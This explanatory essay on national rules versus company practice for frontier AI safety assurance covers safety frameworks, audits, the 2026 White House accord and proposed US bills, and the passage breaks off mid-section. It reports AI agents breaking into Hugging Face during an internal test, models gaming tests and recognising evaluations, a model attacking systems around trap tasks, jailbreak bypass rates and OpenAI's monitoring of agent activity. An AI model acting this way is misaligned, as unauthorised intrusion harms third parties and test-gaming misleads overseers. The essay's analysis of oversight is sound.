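# National rules or company practice: where the safety of AI systems should be assured

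## What safety assurance is and who can provide it

Safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe, based on evidence they can check, that a system is acceptably safe. Aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear operators have done it for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI) it is new, and nobody has settled who should do it. When a developer (a company that trains AI models) declares a new model safe to release, should it have to convince its own executives, its customers, an outside auditor or a public authority before releasing it? And what evidence should convince them?

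Developers have mostly assured the safety of their own systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law.

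### Being safe and being shown to be safe

A model may be safe although nobody has shown it, and a developer can collect many test results for a model that later does harm. AI models are also hard to test because they increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release.

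Older industries ask for a safety case as well as results. In a safety case, a company sets out its evidence and explains step by step why it shows that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

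*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into evidence, argument, objective and scope. If a developer claims that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, the evidence might come from trials in which novices attempt parts of the task with and without the model. The argument is the reasoning for why those trials would have exposed a danger had there been one. The objective is that the model is safe enough, and a statement that the company used the best available tests does not meet it. The scope is the set of conditions under which the claim holds, so a case that relies on filters in the company's own app does not cover a stolen copy that runs without them.

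Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They point out that an aircraft engine is fit to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. In a typical AI safety case, the developer starts with the finished model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it may release it. Such a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the decision. Greenblatt, a critic they discuss, distrusts the format itself and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. On either view, some of the most telling evidence concerns how the company trained the model and what it noticed along the way. Outsiders can check that evidence only if the company gives them access or the law requires it to.

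### The four jobs

Assurance divides into four jobs: setting the standard, producing the evidence, checking the evidence, and acting on the result. For a new aircraft engine, an aviation authority sets the standard, which covers, among much else, what must happen when the engine sucks in a bird. The manufacturer produces the evidence by doing the calculations, keeping the design records and running the bird-strike tests. Engineers at the authority, or people it has authorised, check that evidence. The authority then grants or refuses a certificate, and years later it can ground the fleet if engines start to fail.

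The manufacturer would produce most of the evidence under almost any arrangement, because it has the engine and the people who understand it. The other jobs can shift between parties. Even where the law gives checking to the authority, the manufacturer can end up doing it. Brundage and colleagues read the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification.

*National Governance*, an introductory text from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses a coarser division for AI, into safety standards, regulatory visibility and compliance. "Visibility" is worth splitting into receiving information and being able to check it, because a regulator can receive many documents from a developer and still be unable to tell whether they are accurate.

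### Who does the jobs for a frontier model today

Deployers are the organisations that put an AI system to use, such as a hospital, a bank or a public office. Many companies both develop and deploy AI systems. To learn about a model's safety, a deployer usually starts with the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that the developer releases with the model. An external auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work. Within an audit, Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim (for example, that a certain filter is running), from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

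The national level means public authority that acts for a whole country. Here it also includes the European Union, which legislates for all its member states. Several countries run a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). US states have also passed AI laws. Congress could override them with a national law, which is called preemption. Under floor preemption, the national law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force.

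| Job | Developer | Outside assessors | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Writes its own frontier safety framework | Propose methods and criteria that bind nobody | EU: AI Act, with a Code of Practice. California: SB 53. US federal government: no binding standard for frontier models |
| Producing the evidence | Runs most of the tests and writes the system card | Run some tests, mostly with an ordinary user's access | Safety institutes test some models before release, by agreement |
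| Checking the evidence | Has internal teams review it | A few review a developer's own risk reports; six companies have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | EU: the AI Office can demand information and evaluate models. US federal government: early access if the developer offers it |
| Acting on the result | Decides whether to release, restrict or withdraw the model | Can report problems but cannot stop a release | EU: the AI Office can order corrections and impose fines. US federal government: no approval step, though existing law still applies |

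The American entries rely largely on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). The order also rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance (quoted in Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The public cannot easily judge the process because the government has kept its rulebook private, as Nolan reported in August 2026 (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

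The promise to hire auditors comes from the White House accord of September 2026, which six AI companies signed voluntarily, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The deadline for doing so came out of a later meeting between officials and the signatories, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Developers have more to lose in the EU, where the AI Office can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to CeSIA's summary of the Act.

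Checking looks like the least developed of the four jobs. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most assessors could query a model only as an ordinary user can. Contracts between developers and assessors were confidential, and a typical assessment described a system at one point in time, though the company might soon change it. Auditing in their full sense, with deep and secure access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Some early examples came close, including a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outside testing by AISI and CAISI had also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

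### Three things a rule can target: the model, the company and the use

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant that a software firm has built on a frontier model. A model-based rule requires whoever trained the underlying model to test it. A company-based rule applies to the model's developer as an organisation, so it also covers the developer's security, its internal decisions and the models it never sells. A use-based rule applies to triage and binds the hospital or the software firm, whichever model they chose.

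The EU's AI Act combines two of these. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) recounts how the Act's drafters sorted AI systems by intended use into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, and added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The strictest model duties apply automatically once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which CeSIA estimates would cost tens of millions of euros. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as subject to these duties, on grounds such as its number of users.

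*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, gives two reasons to regulate developers as well as the use of AI. This is a response to supporters of use-based rules, who hold that the law should govern only what people do with a technology. First, a developer can usually assess its model better than a customer can, because it has more expertise and knows more about how the model works. The hospital in the example can find out whether the triage assistant misjudges chest pain, but it is unlikely to find out whether the underlying model can be used to write malicious software. Second, if most companies come to rely on a handful of models, a fault in one could spread widely. Similar concerns are one reason governments already regulate the largest banks directly.

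Model-based rules have a different weakness, which is that they become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the frontier moves constantly and that developers now gain much of a model's ability by training it further after the initial round, which makes "the model" an awkward unit for a statute. It proposes that rules apply to the company instead. Brundage and colleagues similarly prefer to focus on the company, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it without ever reaching a customer.

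A company-based rule has to specify which companies it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold: features of the developer, such as its headcount; the cost of computing; the model's measured abilities; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. A small firm with a model that is very capable at hacking would be covered by a threshold based on ability but not by one based on headcount.

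### From promise to binding rule

Rules also differ in how firmly they bind. A voluntary commitment, the least binding, is a public promise that no law required. Self-regulation is firmer, because the companies in an industry agree on common rules and police one another. Under supervised self-regulation, private bodies write or check the detailed rules while a public authority licenses and oversees those bodies. American financial auditing works roughly this way, since private firms examine company accounts and an oversight board inspects the auditors. A binding rule is the firmest type and imposes a legal duty with a penalty for breach. Its strictest form for AI would be pre-deployment approval, under which a developer may not release a model until a public authority has agreed.

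In 2024, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center placed countries along a similar line, with the United States near the hands-off end, China at the opposite end and the EU in between. It also cautioned that separate measures by individual developers do not amount to industry-wide self-regulation. The 2026 accord goes somewhat further, since its signatories will meet regularly to work out standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), interprets the accord as having no formal enforcement mechanism.

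Some instruments combine binding rules with voluntary practice. The AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most capable models but does not specify what is adequate or what evidence would prove it. The Code of Practice is meant to fill in such duties. Developers need not sign the Code, but doing so gives them a practical way to show that they comply with the Act. A binding rule also does not guarantee a firm regulator. Much of the expertise on AI is in the companies, and an agency that relies on them for it risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

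### Chronology

- July 2023: leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House under President Biden.
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU establish a network for AI safety.
- July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
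- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a state law on transparency in frontier AI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary government access to frontier models.
- September 2026: President Trump and six AI companies sign the White House accord.

### Four positions and the facts that divide them

There are four positions on who should do these jobs. The first would leave them mainly to developers, who know their models best and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. The second would set the standard in binding national rules and give a public agency the power to check the evidence and act on it. The third would give the checking to private auditors whom a public authority licenses and supervises. The fourth would place assurance where AI systems are used, with hospitals, banks and their sector regulators deciding whether a system is safe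 enough for its task.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Trust in developers depends on whether they keep voluntary safety promises and whether competition weakens those promises. Trust in governments depends on whether officials can judge a frontier model and keep their own commitments, and on whether the safety laws now in force have changed what developers do. Other hazardous industries have divided the work of safety assurance in several ways, and their accident records are relevant evidence, although an aircraft design changes far more slowly than an AI model. A more direct test is to ask who found the failure, who reported it and who had the power to act in AI incidents from 2026. In July of that year, for example, a large number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) accessed the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorisation.

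## The case for leaving assurance to developers

The first argument for leaving assurance to developers is their knowledge of the systems they build. A developer has the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), the training data and the staff who built it. A public agency would have to ask for access to all of this and hire people who could make sense of it. A legal analysis in the National Law Review grants that developers may have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders lack, and warns that a rulebook prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete.

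Developers can also change a test quickly. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI worried that its model Astra might already have seen material from a public hacking benchmark, which would have inflated its score. By 1 September the company had built and run a replacement based on more recently disclosed software flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A legislature would probably have needed longer to amend a statute that specified the old benchmark.

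Supporters also worry about choosing the wrong tests, since nobody yet knows which work best. If one developer chooses a poor test, its rivals can use different ones and everyone can compare the results, whereas a bad national rule binds every developer until the government changes it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that rules imposed before any harm has occurred tend to be too prescriptive and to hold back innovation.

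The Trump administration puts more weight on cost. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists removing "onerous regulations" among the president's aims and criticizes the expense of complying with differing state laws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, went further and wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

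Finally, supporters expect customers to punish failure. A bank that no longer trusts one developer's model can buy another's, and a developer with a reputation for dangerous products will struggle to sell them. This seems the weakest part of the case, because customers can react only to failures they hear about, and the people harmed may not be customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own tests. The National Law Review also notes that a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly even when its tests have found unresolved risks.

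Trump said that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). He and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, signed a declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The heads of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia also signed it, as did OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The declaration, much of which the Tribune printed, leaves room for turning the companies' promises into law later.

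### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework starts with a list of risk domains, the kinds of severe harm the developer thinks its models might contribute to. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, is 29 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). OpenAI first published it in December 2023, and it covers dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

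For each domain the developer sets capability thresholds. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the usual safeguards stopped being enough. OpenAI has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
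- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

The developer then evaluates the model against the threshold, using automated benchmarks and experts who try to elicit its best performance. A good score shows that the model has a capability, but a poor one may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Developers therefore sometimes act when they only suspect a capability. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

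When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs), watch for suspicious accounts and protect the weights from theft. It needs several layers because each one can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

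In the last step, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then releases the model, restricts it to certain users or holds it back. Crossing a threshold in OpenAI's framework therefore triggers more protection, and a model can cross the highest one and still be released.

The developer writes each of these steps and can rewrite them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework because recent models required a broader approach. Supporters want this flexibility, but it also lets the company change the standards it has to meet.

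### System cards, internal audit and board committees

A framework sets out what a developer intends to do, and a system card reports what the developer did for one model. The card is often the most detailed account that outsiders get. The developer decides when to publish it, and for Astra, OpenAI left much of the detail on alignment and safeguard testing to a card it promised for launch day.

In an internal audit, a second team inside the company checks whether the first team's controls work. Suppose the safety staff say that a monitor watches training runs for signs of hacking. The internal auditors would list all the runs and check which ones the monitor covered. OpenAI had a gap in this kind of coverage. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the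 work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

A board committee takes the auditors' findings to directors who do not run the company day to day. The committee is a check on management if it can delay a release, but it may change very little if it only receives reports.

A safety case would draw all this material together, and OpenAI's decision on Astra gives some idea of what one would have to contain.

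### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the next level, Critical, in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI acted before it was sure. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It began monitoring every application in which Astra acted as an agent. It also promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

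The Hugging Face break-in had already made OpenAI more cautious, although Astra had no part in it. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.) OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

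The new monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. It presented both the pause and the expense as its own decisions.

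OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI based the designation on several results. Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark, ExploitBench. The replacement benchmark contained 20 serious flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

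After designating Astra, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model attacking something without being asked to. In tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for unprompted attacks, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and set traps around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Astra did not try to do so in any of the tests, while Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of them.

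OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm and announced a restricted release of Astra. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cyber work. People defending computer systems would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's post can be read as a rough safety case, though OpenAI did not call it one. The objective is to show that the risk of severe cyber harm is low enough for release. The evidence is the refusal rate and the traps, and the scope is the product as released, with monitoring switched on and advanced access restricted. The argument is that later safeguards will catch what the first one misses, and this is the weakest part. About one jailbreak in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many of those the later safeguards would stop. The clean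 result on the traps is encouraging, but a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The post also contains no results from the government agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI had promised to involve.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and decided on the release. Supporters of company assurance can fairly point out that less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the designation, and that OpenAI delayed its next flagship model in the meantime. But OpenAI also decided when to end the delay, and the public had little evidence beyond the company's description of the controls that justified ending it.

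### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt a common set of internal and external checks. The one-page document is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence"; "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Trump published it on Truth Social. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted it as a US decision to stay with self-regulation.

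The signatories committed to four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and in use, looking especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

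The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review finds that it creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or government certificate. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds. A company may choose and pay its own auditor, which raises a question about the auditor's independence.

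For two months the accord also had no timetable. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 3 December task force members met the companies and agreed on a first timetable, according to a White House statement cited by CNA. By then SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, had replaced xAI on the list.

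| Layer | Agreed on 3 December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls must be fully working |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How separate it must be from the staff it checks |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, how much access they get and when they must finish an audit |
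| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What it must do about a serious finding |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does at least make some of the promises easy to check, since from 1 January anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is. The quality of the audit will be harder to judge. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the deadline is for hiring an auditor and that there is no deadline for completing the audit.

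The order of the deadlines is also odd, because an auditor hired in December may arrive a month before the company has settled the minimum standards it will be audited against. Under the accord, the auditor comes from outside but checks the evidence against standards that each company sets for itself.

### Whether anyone can punish a broken promise

An obvious objection is that a company can sign the accord, ignore it and suffer no legal consequence. Gold and Talcott report that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but the accord contains none.

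Supporters answer that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. Roughly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. That rule could cover a developer that publicly promises safety checks and doesn't carry them out. The Cato Institute likes this arrangement because companies keep their flexibility while the government can still punish bad actors.

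FTC enforcement works well for some promises and badly for others. If a signatory tells its customers that it has hired an auditor when it has not, that is a false statement of fact, and the FTC would have a strong case. If the company has hired an auditor but given it only two weeks and no access to the training runs, its statement is true, and the accord has no terms on access. If the company's controls fail and a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the FTC would have to show that the controls were not "robust", as the company had promised, and nobody has defined the word. Missing the board meeting would be even harder to punish, because the companies agreed only to "aim" for it.

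An FTC ruling would also usually come after the harm, because the agency has to investigate and then prove its case. A late ruling is little help if the harm is catastrophic.

Cato doubts the government as much as the companies. It asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a developer from legal action. It also asks whether the FTC would wait for a settlement before imposing sanctions, and whether those sanctions would be only financial. The government might also use export controls to keep a company's models off the market, as Cato says it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Without written limits, officials could, with little justification, punish a developer they disliked. Cato therefore wants more law in one respect, to spell out the government's own powers.

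In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI enforcement, whose duties include guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, as described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This guidance could give developers a practical reason to take internal audit seriously, but it could also leave them answering to two agencies with different standards for good controls.

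Companies that never signed are a bigger gap. A new developer that stays out of the accord has made no promise under it, so the FTC cannot pursue it for breaking one. Cato suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of good practice. The law firm Arnold & Porter similarly writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. Establishing such a standard would take lawsuits, and probably a victim to bring the first one.

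Until then, relying on deception law has the side effect of discouraging precise, checkable safety promises. Such promises give the FTC something to enforce, and a developer is safer from enforcement if it publishes vague promises or none, so a cautious company lawyer would advise promising less.

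## The case for binding national rules and a public agency

A law could remove that incentive to stay vague by giving every developer it covered the same duties, whatever each had promised. A company that published nothing about its safety work would be breaking the law.

### The public-interest argument

Supporters of binding rules argue first that AI developers have a reason to take more risk than the public would choose. A developer that spends another month on containment bears the cost of the delay, but if it skips the work and something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on other people. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI contained the agents that broke into its systems. Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of the harm, but only after it has happened and only if the company has the money.

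In 2023 Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecoms regulator), warned in an article for the think tank Brookings that the AI race was "happening without a referee". He and Blair Levin later predicted, in *With AI we need both competition and safety*, that without uniform and enforceable standards some companies would cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences.

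A public authority also has powers that no company or private auditor has. It can demand documents that a developer would rather not share, bind companies that never signed the White House accord and order a model off the market. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), Hatheway discusses Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. The decision may have been responsible, but she objects to a system in which safety depends on who happens to be chief executive. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler similarly criticizes the accord because it leaves the companies free to define their own oversight.

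Supporters of self-regulation also have a reason to want the government to hold these powers. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to the American nuclear industry's own safety institute argues that companies police themselves partly because they fear stricter regulation. He thinks the government may no longer be able to make that threat credible in AI.

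The last argument for binding national rules is about public consent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. A poll doesn't show which rule legislators should write, and people might change their minds once they saw the drawbacks of a pause. But the results are hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to companies.

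But voters elected Donald Trump, and he chose the voluntary accord. The consent argument is therefore strongest for a statute that Congress has debated in public, and weaker for whatever officials decide. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, supports regulation but concedes that Congress often fails to vote even on popular bills with support in both parties, which she blames on money in politics.

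Khan first wants enforcers to respond to the Hugging Face break-in with existing product liability, negligence and consumer protection rules, which she notes already apply to AI companies. She then wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the AI giants. She distrusts self-regulation partly because Meta's oversight initiatives from around 2018 seem to her mostly an attempt to hold off the government.

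### From disclosure to licensing

A national authority could have several tools, most of which appear in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties.

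Mandatory disclosure is the lightest form of regulation because the authority needs to know which developers the law covers but can leave the testing to them. Under the bill, a developer would have to publish its risk assessments and their results before or at the release of a new frontier model. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The information comes early, but nobody has to agree with it before the developer releases the model. The bill also bans false statements in the release report only when the developer knows it is misleading people.

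The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell the police within 24 hours. The 72 hours run from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a company with patchy monitoring might report very late. The bill also does not define "loss of control", so lawyers would have to argue over whether it covers agents that attack another company during a test.

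Required audits take place on a schedule, and the authority has to know that the auditor is competent and independent and has seen everything it asked for. Under the bill, large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, and the very largest would also need a licensed private body to judge whether those frameworks were good enough. The bill counts safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to reconcile with the public-interest argument, because a very profitable and useful model could pass while carrying a serious risk to people who gain little from it.

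Pre-deployment approval is the most demanding option for officials. They have to decide whether a model is safe enough for its planned use, with tests that may miss dangerous abilities. If they are wrong, they either allow the release of a dangerous product or hold back a useful one. Hatheway compares this approach to the regulation of medicines, which companies must put through clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration.

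Licensing can apply to a company or a facility as well as to a model. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator should license both the release of models and the data centres used to train them. Wheeler wants a dedicated regulator, but in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) he opposes licensing as impractical and anti-competitive. He prefers technical and behavioural standards that the regulator would write and enforce.

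The FRONTIER Act would require something like a licence. A large developer could not build, release or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day it had no statement on file. But the statement contains little beyond names, addresses and owners, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

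### How an emergency order would work

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model at any stage, including during training. To issue one, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is roughly a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would not cover a model that did a little harm to millions of people.

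Suppose a developer's auditor discovers that a model in training is attacking power grids. The auditor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The steps after that are:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
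2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days and needs a new finding each time the Secretary renews it.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

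A company that ignored an order suspending a model would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer couldn't get around it by training a copy.

The procedure is fast because, unless the developer brings a constitutional claim, no judge can lift a provisional order before the final order is issued. A mistaken order could therefore delay a company by more than a month. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official, so a politician makes the decision. In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That partly answers the Cato Institute's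 complaint about the government using export controls against Anthropic's models, although officials could still act if they gave another reason.

### Anthropic's agency and the rival bills

Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic wants a new agency that could test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even if the danger isn't imminent. The FRONTIER Act doesn't grant this power. Because the agency could block Anthropic's own products, it doesn't fit Khan's description of the September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as letting AI companies police themselves.

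Blocking releases would still not prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no release to block. The emergency order could apply to a model at that stage, but only if the Secretary learned of the danger in time.

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The bill's reach depends on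 whether a model must meet all of the criteria or only some. If some are enough, the bill could cover models that people use now, since OpenAI's Astra has already broken out of a hardened browser in testing.

A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is narrower. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would require companies to build the technical means to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

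| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Training, release or internal use | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's proposal | A new agency | Release | Before release, on finding a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by statute | Advanced AI development, and any release of superintelligence | Development stops until a new agency exists |
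| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A system the developer is running | After certain catastrophic incidents, in Crowell & Moring's account |

OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal safety institute, to become the government's main testing body, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's agenda does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

### The June draft and the July bill

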